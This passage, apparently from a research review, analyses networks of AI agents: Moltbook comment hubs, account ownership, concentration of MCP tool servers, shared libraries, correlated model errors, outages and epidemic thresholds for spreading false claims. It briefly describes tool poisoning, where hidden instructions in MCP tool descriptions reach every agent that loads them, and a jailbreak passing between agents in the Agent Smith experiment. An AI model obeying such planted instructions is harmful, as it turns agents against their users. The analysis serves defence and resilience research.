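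Missing comments also lower measured reciprocity. Holtz could collect up to 1,000 comments per post, while Price and colleagues could collect only 100. For 30 January, he has about 57,600 comments and they have 3,040. Suppose a dataset includes a random share q of all links. If it includes one link of a mutual pair, it includes the other with probability q, so a true reciprocity of r would be measured as rq. If true reciprocity were 20% and the dataset included a tenth of the links, measured reciprocity would be 2%. The losses here are not random, because popular posts lose the most comments, but the example shows how easily a measured value of 1% could arise in a network with far more mutual contact.

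Even 20% is low compared with the 30% to 70% that Holtz cites for some human online networks. He also found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. Feng and colleagues, using a month of data and over three million comments, found that 2.9% of pairs commented on each other. Agents often fail to reciprocate comments, though how often depends on the dataset.

### Do the hubs influence anyone?

A hub in a comment network attracts or produces many comments, but it does not necessarily change what other agents do. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for such influence in 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments and concluded that there was almost none.

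They first checked whether the same agents ranked highest every day. For each day, they calculated every agent's PageRank, a score based on the comments an agent receives, with more weight given to comments from high-scoring agents. They sorted the agents by score, found the widest gap between neighbours in the ranking, and called every agent above it a supernode. There were fewer than ten supernodes each day, and their identities varied from day to day.

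The small number of supernodes means little, because the widest gap in a heavy-tailed ranking almost always lies near the top, so this method would find few supernodes in nearly any such network. The turnover is more informative, but some accounts seem to have attracted attention over the whole period even though the daily leader changed. The agent eudaemon_0 has the highest PageRank both in Price and colleagues' twelve-day network and in the snapshot by Li, Ma and colleagues. It also received the most comments in Li, Li and Zhou's data, though its 4,462 comments are only about 0.24% of the total. The three datasets overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

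The same researchers then tested whether agents adapt, using a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning:

- *Feedback.* They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and asked whether its next ten moved towards the best-rated 30% and away from the worst-rated 30%. The average movement was zero, and the results looked the same after they shuffled the ratings.
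- *Contact.* They compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post, with about twenty on each side. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the one it had commented on. Random posts from the same day gave much the same result.
- *Recognition.* They published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Fifteen drew any comments, and only one drew references to accounts or posts that existed.

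The comparisons with shuffled ratings and random posts make the first two tests fairly convincing about the subject matter of an agent's later posts. But the tests need agents with long posting records, and the average author in the data wrote between seven and eight posts. An account that publishes hundreds may well be following a fixed script. The tests would also miss an agent that copied a link, ran a command or changed its tone within one conversation.

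#### The case for some influence

Feng and colleagues reach a different conclusion about feedback. They found that agents with high reputation scores wrote up to about 60% of their posts after their most-upvoted one. Among 9,214 agents with a written persona, 71% wrote posts that matched their persona less closely after their most-upvoted post than before it.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if an agent's best post fell at a random point in its history, about half of its posts would come after it. For agents with middling reputation scores, the share dropped to about 35%. Agents also drifted from their personas over time, with average similarity falling from 0.509 after one day to 0.476 after seven, so a before-and-after comparison would show a change even if votes had no effect. Li, Li and Zhou used a shuffled baseline to account for this, so their result on whether votes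 steer the content of posts is more reliable. They did not test whether votes make agents post more often, which remains possible.

The evidence for influence within a thread is better. Feng and colleagues used a language model to label hostile text and found that 3.6% of comments under ordinary posts were hostile, compared with 13.7% under hostile posts. After a hostile early comment, the share of hostile replies rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. However, hostile posts may be about contentious subjects, which would draw angry comments whatever the tone of the post.

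Ben Chaabane and colleagues studied the milder category of negative sentiment across 1.48 million comments. Replies to negative text were negative 29.7% of the time, compared with 19.7% when the researchers matched replies to parents at random, so the tone of an agent's reply depends on the tone of the text it answers. The effect is mostly local, since the average tone of posts on one day predicted the tone of the next day's comments no better than that of the same day's comments.

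Their table of replies allows a rough estimate of how far a negative tone travels. Negative, neutral and positive text drew negative replies 29.7%, 17.4% and 11.3% of the time. Replies to negative text were themselves 29.7% negative, 53.4% neutral and 17.0% positive. If each reply depends only on the text directly above it, the chance that the second reply is negative is

0.297 × 0.297 + 0.534 × 0.174 + 0.170 × 0.113 ≈ 0.20

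That is almost exactly the share of all comments that are negative (19.6%). By this estimate, the original tone has almost disappeared after two replies, and few threads get that far.

The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. An agent's replies follow the tone of the text it is answering to some degree, but these tests detect no effect of the exchange on the posts it writes later. A hub could still matter because many agents read its text at once. Ben chaabane and colleagues found that removing the most active 10% of agents cut the share of negative replies to negative text from 29.7% to 23.5%. Heavy users seem to account for part of the effect, but removing them also changes the overall mix of comments, and the researchers give no new random baseline. Settling whether hubs matter would require comparing similar agents after they read a hub and after they read an ordinary account,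 which no study of Moltbook has done.

### Who is behind the accounts?

Each node in these networks is an account, which may not be an independent agent. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. The breach that revealed these figures also showed that a person could post directly under any agent's name.

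OpenClaw agents wake on a regular cycle, and Li used this to estimate how much of the activity was autonomous. For each account, he divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. A low value means steady timing, as expected from a program on a schedule. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which he reads as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which he reads as a sign of human prompting, and the rest fell between.

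The lower threshold is probably too strict. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random share p of those occasions would score √(1 − p), so it would count as autonomous only if it posted more than three-quarters of the times it woke. An agent that posted half the time would score 0.71 and fall in the middle group even with no human involvement. Scores above 1 need another explanation, which could be a human, a changed schedule or an outage. After the 44-hour shutdown, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Every account needed a person to log it in again, so this difference is better evidence of which agents had attentive owners than of who wrote the posts, though Li treats it as confirmation.

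Automation by a few operators distorts the network more directly. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another, until the platform intervened and their share fell almost overnight to 0.5%. In Li, Li and Zhou's larger dataset, the three busiest commenters wrote about a quarter of all comments. Part of the heavy tail in out-degree therefore comes from a few scripts.

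The site's design also shapes the links between agents. According to Li, 85.9% of first contacts began when one agent found another's new post, rather than through mentions, direct messages or trending content. A forum that showed agents different posts would probably have produced different hubs from the same population. Agents that pass work along a company's fixed workflow have no such feed, so Moltbook is a poor guide to how their links are distributed.

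## What do agents share beneath their conversations, and what fails with it?

When Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, agents that had never exchanged a comment stopped posting at the same time because they used the same site. The site was part of their dependency network, which also included the models, tool servers, software libraries and hosts they relied on.

Nobody appears to have mapped the whole dependency network of a deployed population. Researchers have measured parts of it, including where tool servers run, what code they contain and which models applications call.

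### Where the tool servers run

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format that lets AI applications discover and use tools offered by outside programs. A program that offers tools this way, such as a search engine or a database, is called an MCP server and can run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. Of the 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 20 support MCP.

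Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 remote servers from two public registries. Of the 76 that answered, 65 had addresses on the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Google, Amazon and one other network had three servers each, and Microsoft and another network had one each.

Sohail summarized these shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. If network i has a share sᵢ of the servers, then

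HHI = Σᵢ sᵢ²

The index is 1 if one network has every server, and 1/n if n networks have equal shares. Sohail counts anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated, following American competition guidelines. The 76 servers score

(65² + 3 × 3² + 2 × 1²) / 76² = 0.736

This figure depends heavily on how Sohail chose the servers. He drew 150 from Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts servers, and took all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry. Of these, 56 from Smithery and 20 from the official registry answered. All 56 Smithery servers had addresses under a single Smithery domain, and none of the other 20 did. Sohail acknowledges that the ratio of 150 to 29 inflates Smithery's share of the total.

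The shared domain makes it likely that all 56 Smithery servers are on Cloudflare, although the paper does not state this outright. If they are, the other 20 servers divide into 9, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1, and the index falls to

(9² + 3 × 3² + 2 × 1²) / 20² = 0.275

Even this figure is slightly too high, because the formula counts each server as sharing a network with itself, which matters in a sample of only 20. The chance that two different servers in the sample share a network is 90/380, or 0.24, which is just below the threshold.

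Leaving out Smithery also makes Sohail's sample look more like the wider population. In the full sample, only 10% of servers let a stranger list their tools. None of Smithery's servers did, but 7 of the 17 others that gave a clear response did, or 41%. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used internet search engines for security researchers to find 7,973 live remote servers, and 40.55% of them exposed tools without authentication.

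*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports that Cloudflare holds 40.0% of 1.38 million address records for ordinary websites and Amazon holds 16.9%. The published shares imply an HHI of 0.19 to 0.20. Cloudflare's share of the 20 servers outside Smithery is similar, at 45%, but with so few servers the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. There is therefore no good evidence that tool servers outside Smithery are more concentrated than the web in general.

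Agents do use Smithery, though, so the HHI of 0.275 is too low for the whole population if Smithery hosts a large part of it. If Smithery hosted a third of all remote servers, and the rest were spread like these 20, Cloudflare's share would be 63% and the HHI would be 0.43. The population also changes quickly, and Sohail's measurements date from June 2025. Padilla (2026) reports in *Exposed by Design* that there were more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026, and that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one survey had disappeared three days later.

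An internet address shows which network receives a request, but the program that answers it may run elsewhere. Servers with addresses on different networks could therefore depend on the same cloud, and the HHI would not reflect this.

Agents whose owners run their own models are hosted differently. Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own machine, and *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked 152,137 internet addresses where such a model was open to the public. Of the 65,747 addresses with a recorded hostname, 30% belonged to the largest cloud companies and 23% to companies that rent out virtual servers. These are only the installations that owners left exposed, but they show that the failure of one host would not stop all such models.

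### A thousand agents on one host

Suppose each of 1,000 agents is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, an average of 10 are down at any moment, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. More than 25 would be down less than 0.01% of the time.

If all 1,000 agents instead rely on one host that is down 1% of the time, the average number down is still 10, but all 1,000 are down 1% of the time and none are down the other 99%. The standard deviation is about 99. An operator who recorded only each agent's availability would see 99% in both cases.

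An operator might give the same task to three agents so that two serve as backups, with each agent down one time in a hundred. If the agents fail independently, all three are down together one time in a million. If they share a host and its failures cause the downtime, all three are down together one time in a hundred, so the two backups do not reduce the risk of an outage.

Most populations lie between these extremes. If N agents are divided among several hosts, and each host is down a fraction p of the time independently of the others, the standard deviation of the number down is

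N × √(p(1 − p) × HHI)

The HHI of the hosts therefore determines how much the number of failed agents varies. The table shows this for 1,000 agents with p = 1%.

| How the agents are divided | HHI | Average down | Standard deviation | Time with at least half down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate host for each agent | 0.001 | 10 | 3 | Practically none |
| Like the 20 servers outside Smithery | 0.275 | 10 | 52 | 0.05% |
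| Like all 76 servers | 0.736 | 10 | 85 | 1% |
| One host for all | 1 | 10 | 99 | 1% |

Correcting Sohail's sample lowers the standard deviation by less than 40%, but at least half the agents are down at once only one-twentieth as often. After the correction, no single network has half the agents, so two must fail together. An operator worried about losing most of a population should check the largest network's share of agents as well as the HHI.

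### Shared code and shared tools

Agents also share libraries, which fail differently from hosts. Each server normally has its own copy of a library, which keeps working if the site that distributes it goes down. But a flaw in the library is in every copy, and may do no harm until something, such as an attack, triggers it. When a host recovers, so do all its users, but each server's owner has to fix their own copy of a flawed library.

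In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) examined 8,060 MCP server projects. Of these, 55.0% used JavaScript and 38.3% used Python, so a flaw in a package popular in either language could affect thousands of servers. Owners had not updated 21.9% of the projects for more than a year, so those projects might never receive a fix.

Guo and colleagues describe this as a monoculture and give the example of Java servers, which overwhelmingly use a set of libraries called Spring. A serious vulnerability in Spring came to light in 2022. But only 126 of the projects are in Java, so a similar flaw could directly affect at most 1.6% of all the projects. Servers in the same language don't necessarily use the same libraries, so the language shares are a better guide to where a flaw could spread widely than to how many servers any one flaw would affect.

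Applications that call the servers also share code. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that 81.1% of 1,723 applications use an official software kit to communicate with MCP servers. Official kits exist for at least seven programming languages, so a bug in one kit would not necessarily affect the others. A mistake in the protocol itself could affect every kit, as well as the 18.9% of applications whose developers wrote their own code.

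A tool server that is running normally can also harm the agents that use it. Each MCP tool has a description in ordinary language, which the agent's model reads when deciding what to do. In an attack called tool poisoning, somebody hides instructions in that description. The instructions reach every agent that loads it, even if the agents never exchange messages. Sohail's scanner found no poisoned descriptions in the seven servers it could inspect, but another 63 required a login and could not be checked, so the prevalence of tool poisoning is unknown.

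*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that is the nearest thing to a map of these links. It covers 78,302 possible server projects, 662,693 library dependencies that they declare, and 5,138 links between software projects and the servers listed in their settings. It could show which servers and libraries have the most incoming links. But a project may list a server and never call it, so the dataset can't show how many agents would stop if that server failed.

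### One model per application

The market for models is less concentrated than Sohail's sample of tool servers. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models from many companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, reports that the largest supplier on OpenRouter had 19% of usage and that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, was about 0.115. The HHI for cloud computing was 0.141, although three companies held 63% of the market.

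*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives a higher figure for model providers, 0.209 at the start of 2026, down from 0.456 three years earlier. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so their usage may well be more varied than average.

Individual applications use a much narrower range of models than the market as a whole. Only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month that *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined. Some of the rest may have a backup that they did not need that month, but most applications appear to depend on one model in normal use. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, nine of 30 agents explicitly let users choose among providers.

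Competition between providers therefore limits how many agents one model failure can stop, but it does not protect an agent that can use only one model. The OpenRouter shares also do not count OpenRouter itself, which handles every request in the data.

### Different models, same mistakes

An application with two models can switch to the second when the first is unavailable. The second model is less useful against mistakes, because it helps only when it is right and the first is wrong.

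In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

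Random choice is a weak comparison, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Questions also differ in difficulty, which affects how often two models fail together. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. But if half the questions are so easy that neither model fails, and each fails independently on 40% of the rest, both are wrong on 8%, twice as many, even though they share no particular flaw.

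Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this objection on data from the same two leaderboards. They estimated the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model, then looked for agreement between models that these estimates did not explain. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This does not settle the question, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same weakness, a question that exposes it looks hard. When they used only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the method found almost no excess agreement. As they added models from other companies, the excess agreement reappeared. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether the models on Helm are independent or so alike that the method misses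 their similarity.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting answers in a different way. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models. On their scale of shared errors, 0 means no more than this estimate predicts, and 1 is the maximum possible. They also measured how similar the models' ordinary writing was by compressing their responses together, because texts with similar patterns compress better together. Pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 on shared errors, compared with 0.086 for the least similar pairs.

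Choosing models that write differently might therefore reduce shared errors, although Tieman and Markou did not test whether it improves a group's answers. Their correction accounts for tempting wrong answers, but it calculates how often both models should be wrong from their overall error rates, as in the 4% example, so some of the remaining excess could still come from hard questions.

For someone using a second model as a check, the rate of joint failure matters whatever its cause. In the example above, the second model misses 40% of the first model's mistakes, rather than the 20% its overall error rate suggests. The best response does depend on the cause, because a more varied set of models would help with a shared blind spot but may not help with questions that are hard for every model.

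Voting among models has given disappointing results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this does not show that the group knew almost everything, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

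Similar results exist for computer programs, where a test can check the answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues gave twelve models 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independence would predict. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if errors were independent.

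The failures can be hard to notice because they look like successful checks. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that agents with the same weakness may all confidently reach the same wrong conclusion without any of them raising an alarm.

Shared judgements can affect people even when the agents never communicate. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings were unrelated. Not all of this gap is error, because good recruiters would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model misjudges has fewer independent chances at other firms than the number of firms suggests.

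### When several services stop together

On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's video app Sora and, reportedly, Anthropic's Claude. It lasted about five and a half hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have separate models, but a user who switched from one company's service to the other's could have found both unavailable. Market shares for models would not have revealed this shared dependence on Cloudflare.

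Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change to a database's permissions and rules out an attack. The change caused a file to double in size, and the system sent that file to every machine in the network (Prince, quoted in Willison, 2025). The software on those machines could not accept a file that large, so it failed. Cloudflare has many machines in many places, which protects it if one breaks. In this outage, all of them received the same file and had the same size limit, so having more machines did not help.

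The models may have been working throughout. Visitors saw an error page from Cloudflare, which stood between them and the services. An agent that could reach its model only through Cloudflare would have lost access to it either way.

It is not always clear whether failures have a common cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September 2026. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. The companies identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, so the timing may have been a coincidence or the result of a hidden dependency. If each service were down at random 1% of the time, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year on average. Pure chance therefore looks unlikely, but outages may not be random in time. Users who leave one failed service can also overload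 the next, which would be a cascade rather than a common cause.

### Removing agents from a conversation

A failure can also damage a population by removing agents that connect others. In 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási used a map of the Internet to show that a network with hubs withstands random losses much better than the removal of its best-connected nodes.

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, repeated this kind of test on Moltbook. They used 1.54 million comments to link accounts that had commented on one another's posts, ignoring the direction of the links. They then removed accounts either at random or starting with those with the highest in-degree or out-degree. The table shows the largest group that remained connected, as a share of its original size.

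| Accounts removed | Random | Highest in-degree | Highest out-degree | Most that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Removing 20% of accounts at random leaves nearly all the others connected. Removing the same number of accounts with the highest in-degree leaves 49% of the original group in one connected piece, and removing those with the highest out-degree leaves 15%. The in-degree result matches the theory, but the much greater damage from removing prolific commenters needs more explanation.

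One account wrote 120,969 comments, or 7.9% of the total, while the median account wrote one. More than a quarter of accounts wrote none, so their only links come from comments they received. If most of those comments came from a few prolific commenters, removing these commenters would cut many accounts off from the network. Sodano and colleagues interpret prolific commenters as holding the network together, but the data do not show who read what, and an account that never read those comments would lose nothing when they stopped.

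A network of agents can therefore lose connectivity without losing function. An agent can usually continue its own task without contact with the others. Agents on Moltbook also find one another mainly through new posts, so they can make new links after a popular account disappears. The test doesn't account for these new links, because it removes accounts from a fixed record of past comments. A break in the network can even be useful if it stops something harmful from spreading, since hubs pass on bad instructions as well as good ones. Lost connectivity is more serious for a team in which each agent hands work to the next, because a missing link can stop the job.

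Agents can also stop working while the recorded conversation network stays intact. If every agent uses the same model and that model goes down, all accounts and recorded links remain, but no agent replies. A test that removes agents one at a time in order of degree would not reveal this risk.

When a host or model fails and disables only some of the agents, the effect on the conversation network depends on which agents it served. If a provider serves 20% of the accounts, spread evenly across popular and obscure positions, its failure would resemble the random removal in the table, and the remaining agents would stay almost fully connected. If the same provider serves most of the prolific commenters, the effect would be closer to the last column of removals. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which model and host each account uses, which the comment data do not include.

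Most of the failures in the dependency network would occur even if agents never exchanged messages. A host outage would still stop all its agents, a flawed library would leave its users open to the same attack, and a poisoned tool description would reach every agent that loaded it. Agents on similar models would also make many of the same mistakes when given the same questions. By contrast, losing a hub in the conversation network affects other agents only if they rely on its messages.

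Some failures depend on both the infrastructure beneath the agents and the interactions between them. Suppose one agent stops because its host is down, and a second agent, whose own host and model are working, is waiting for the first one's results. The outage would have stopped the first agent even if the two had never communicated, but it stops the second only because they work together. How far the delay spreads from there depends on which agents are waiting for which.

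## When does the network decide how far a one-contact contagion spreads?

A false statement in a message, unlike a host outage, affects only the agents that read it and spreads further only if they repeat it. If one reading can be enough for an agent to accept and repeat the statement, it spreads by simple contagion, and researchers can use epidemic theory to estimate whether it will die out.

Several kinds of agent failure plausibly need only one contact to spread. An agent told that a dataset has moved to a new address may have no way to check and no reason to wait for a second message. An agent that loads a faulty shared file has the fault at once, and it passes the fault on if it copies part of the file into its own work. If no agent copies from the file, the failures have a common cause and are not contagion. Malicious input can also spread through one contact. *Reliability-Contagion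 Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) cites the *Agent Smith* experiment, in which a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules, passed between agents that met in random pairs. Failures that need several contacts follow different rules.

### The epidemic threshold

In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, an infected agent passes the infection across each link at rate λ and recovers at rate 1, after which it can be infected again. The average infection therefore lasts one unit of time, and λ is the average number of times an infected agent would pass the infection across one link before recovering. For AI agents, infection could mean repeating a false claim, and recovery could mean correcting it or losing it from memory.

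Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, used this model to explain why some types of computer virus survived for an average of 14 months while infecting only a tiny fraction of computers. In standard theory, this would happen only if their spreading rates all lay just above the level needed to survive. The physicists proposed instead that the viruses spread on a network with hubs.

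Their calculation treats all agents of the same degree as alike, and assumes that links join agents at random in proportion to their degrees. Let ρₖ be the infected share of the agents with k links, and Θ the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected agent. Then

dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ

The first term describes recovery, and the second describes new infection, which rises with the number of links an agent has. Almost nobody is infected at the start, so 1 − ρₖ is close to 1 and can be dropped.

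An agent with k links is k times as likely to be at the end of a random link as an agent with one. If P(k) is the share of agents with k links and ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree, it follows that Θ = Σₖ kP(k)ρₖ / ⟨k⟩. Multiplying the first equation by kP(k)/⟨k⟩ and adding up over all degrees gives

dΘ/dt = (λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1)Θ

where ⟨k²⟩ is the mean squared degree. The infection grows if the bracket is positive, which requires λ to be above the epidemic threshold:

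λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

*Immunization of complex networks* gives this ratio. The degree is squared because an agent with many links is more likely to catch the infection and then passes it to more agents.

If 1,000 agents have four links each, the mean degree is 4 and the mean squared degree is 16, so the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If 990 agents instead have three links and ten hubs have 103, the mean degree is still 4, but the mean squared degree is (990 × 9 + 10 × 10,609)/1,000, or 115. The threshold falls to 4/115, or about 0.035. An infection with λ = 0.1 would die out in the first network and persist in the second, although both have 2,000 links.

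### Protecting hubs or protecting agents at random

An operator might protect some agents so that they neither accept nor repeat a false claim, for example by checking everything they read. If a random share g of the agents is protected, each link leads to an unprotected agent with probability 1 − g, so the threshold rises from λc to λc/(1 − g). Protecting ten random agents out of 1,000 leaves the threshold at 0.035, because the chance that they include any hub is only about one in ten. To stop an infection with λ = 0.1, the operator would have to protect 65% of the agents at random.

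Protecting the ten hubs instead raises the threshold to about 0.40. The hubs hold 1,030 of the 4,000 link ends, so protecting them blocks about a quarter of the other agents' links. The remaining population has no hubs and an average of 2.2 usable links per agent. The threshold is higher than in the equal-degree network because the infection has fewer links to use.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same contrast in simulations with λ = 0.25. On a heavy-tailed network, they estimated that protecting the best-connected 16% of nodes ended the infection, whereas random protection had to cover nearly every node to do so. On a 6,313-node map of the Internet, protecting a random quarter of the nodes reduced the infected share by less than half. In a network whose nodes had similar degrees, protecting about 39% at random was enough to end the infection, and choosing the best-connected nodes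 worked no better.

An operator who does not know which agents are hubs can still find some of them. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes a method that picks agents at random, asks each to name one contact, and protects the contacts. In the example, a randomly named contact is a hub about 26% of the time, compared with 1% for a randomly picked agent. The review also describes a strategy that splits the network into pieces of similar size, which can require protecting far fewer agents than targeting hubs does. In the earlier network of two groups joined by one bridge, this strategy would protect an agent at the bridge, even though that agent is not a hub.

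### What changes the threshold

The formula assumes that a hub uses all its links fully, in both directions, and that links are otherwise random. The table shows how the threshold in the example changes when some of these assumptions fail.

| 1,000 agents, average of four links | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Four links each | 0.25 |
| Ten hubs with 103 links, the rest with three | 0.035 |
| The same, with fixed links and at most one per pair | about 0.06 |
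| The same formula, but hubs have time for only 20 contacts | 0.31 |
| Hubs read only 20 contacts, but all 103 read them | 0.14 |
| Ten agents read 103 others, and ten different agents have 103 readers | 0.27 |

**Size.** In an infinitely large heavy-tailed network, the mean squared degree can be infinite, which makes the threshold zero. Real populations are finite, so their threshold is always above zero, but it can fall as they grow. For the type of network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, with a mean degree of 6, their approximation gives a threshold of about 0.097 for 1,000 agents and 0.048 for a million. If every agent had exactly six contacts, the threshold would be 0.167 at any size. Chance also eventually ends every SIS infection in a finite population. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) therefore defines the threshold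 as the point above which survival time grows very steeply with population size. For a team of four agents, this threshold is of little use in predicting any single run.

The formula is exact when links constantly change. If links are fixed, the threshold is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a grid with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. Random linking in the example would give each pair of hubs an average of 103 × 103/4,000, or 2.65, links. If each pair can have only one link, the threshold is about 0.06, still only a quarter of the equal-degree value.

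Castellano and Pastor-Satorras also show that one hub can keep an infection alive by itself. It infects many contacts before recovering, and one of them infects it again. This happens when λ exceeds 1/√k for a hub with k contacts, or about 0.099 for a hub with 103. It requires reinfection, so it would not happen among agents that remember a correction. Hubs would still matter among such agents, because the degree-based threshold in the example is 4/111 if recovered agents are immune, almost the same as before.

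**Limits on contact.** A hub may not have time to read or answer everyone. Joo and Lebowitz's *Behavior of susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on heterogeneous networks with saturation* models this by weakening a busy agent's links in both directions and replacing its degree in ⟨k²⟩ with a capped value. With a cap of 20, the example network has a threshold of 0.31, so the hubs no longer make it more vulnerable than the equal-degree network. An AI agent's limits may apply only to reading, though, since any number of agents can read one post. Applying the cap only to what the hubs read gives a threshold of 0.14, so the hubs still make the network more vulnerable.

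**One-way links.** When links have a direction, the same derivation replaces the squared degree with the number of agents an agent reads multiplied by the number that read it. This product is large only when the same agent reads many others and has many readers. If ten agents each read 103 others but have three readers, and ten different agents each have 103 readers but read three others, the threshold is 4/15, or 0.27. Tanimoto (2011), in *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks*, found that the threshold of a heavy-tailed network approaches zero when in-degree and out-degree are highly correlated. On Moltbook the correlation was only 0.21, so the hubs there probably lower the threshold less than their total number of links suggests. One-way links also make it harder for an infection to return to where it started. Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Epidemic threshold in directed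 networks*, found that increasing the share of one-way links raised the threshold.

Loosely joined groups can delay an infection without changing the threshold much. In the network of two 50-agent groups joined by one bridge, the threshold is about 0.02, the same as for one group alone. At λ = 0.05, an infection that takes hold reaches about 59% of its group within a few recovery times and stays near that level. It then crosses the bridge at a rate of 0.05 × 0.59, or about once in 34 recovery times, and about four in ten crossings die out. On Moltbook the delay would probably be much shorter, because more than two-thirds of comment links join different groups.

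*Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* reports that highly clustered heavy-tailed networks have an epidemic threshold well above zero, even when randomly wired ones do not. It suggests that the difference depends on whether the hubs link to one another, so clustering may not be the direct cause.

### A fixed message budget

In the SIS model, an agent with more links sends more messages. An agent that pays for each message, or has a fixed number of turns, may instead have to divide a limited number of messages among its contacts. Yang, Wang and colleagues studied this case for infections that leave immunity in *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity*. If every infected node makes A contacts per step, the threshold is 1/A on any network to which the degree-based approximation applies. Hubs still catch the infection early, but they pass it on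 no more often than other nodes.

Niu and colleagues apply the same idea to a false claim among language-model agents. Each agent is in one of four states:

- *Susceptible:* the claim is absent from the messages it is working with, and it has no correction in memory.
- *Exposed:* it has received the claim but has not repeated it.
- *Infectious:* it states, uses or forwards the claim as true.
- *Corrected:* it rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

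An exposed agent may adopt the claim or reject it before passing it on. An infectious agent may later correct itself, and a corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses the correction. A susceptible agent can also check the claim in advance and go straight to the corrected state. Niu and colleagues label each state from an agent's messages, since nobody can observe what an agent believes.

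If all agents are alike and each link carries the same traffic, the claim initially spreads when

q × τ × Λ > 1

Here q is the chance that exposure leads an agent to adopt the claim, allowing for agents that already have a correction. τ is the average exposure that an infectious agent sends across one link before correcting itself, and Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. In a network where every agent has k links, Λ equals k, so adding links makes spread easier. Hubs can raise Λ well above the mean degree.

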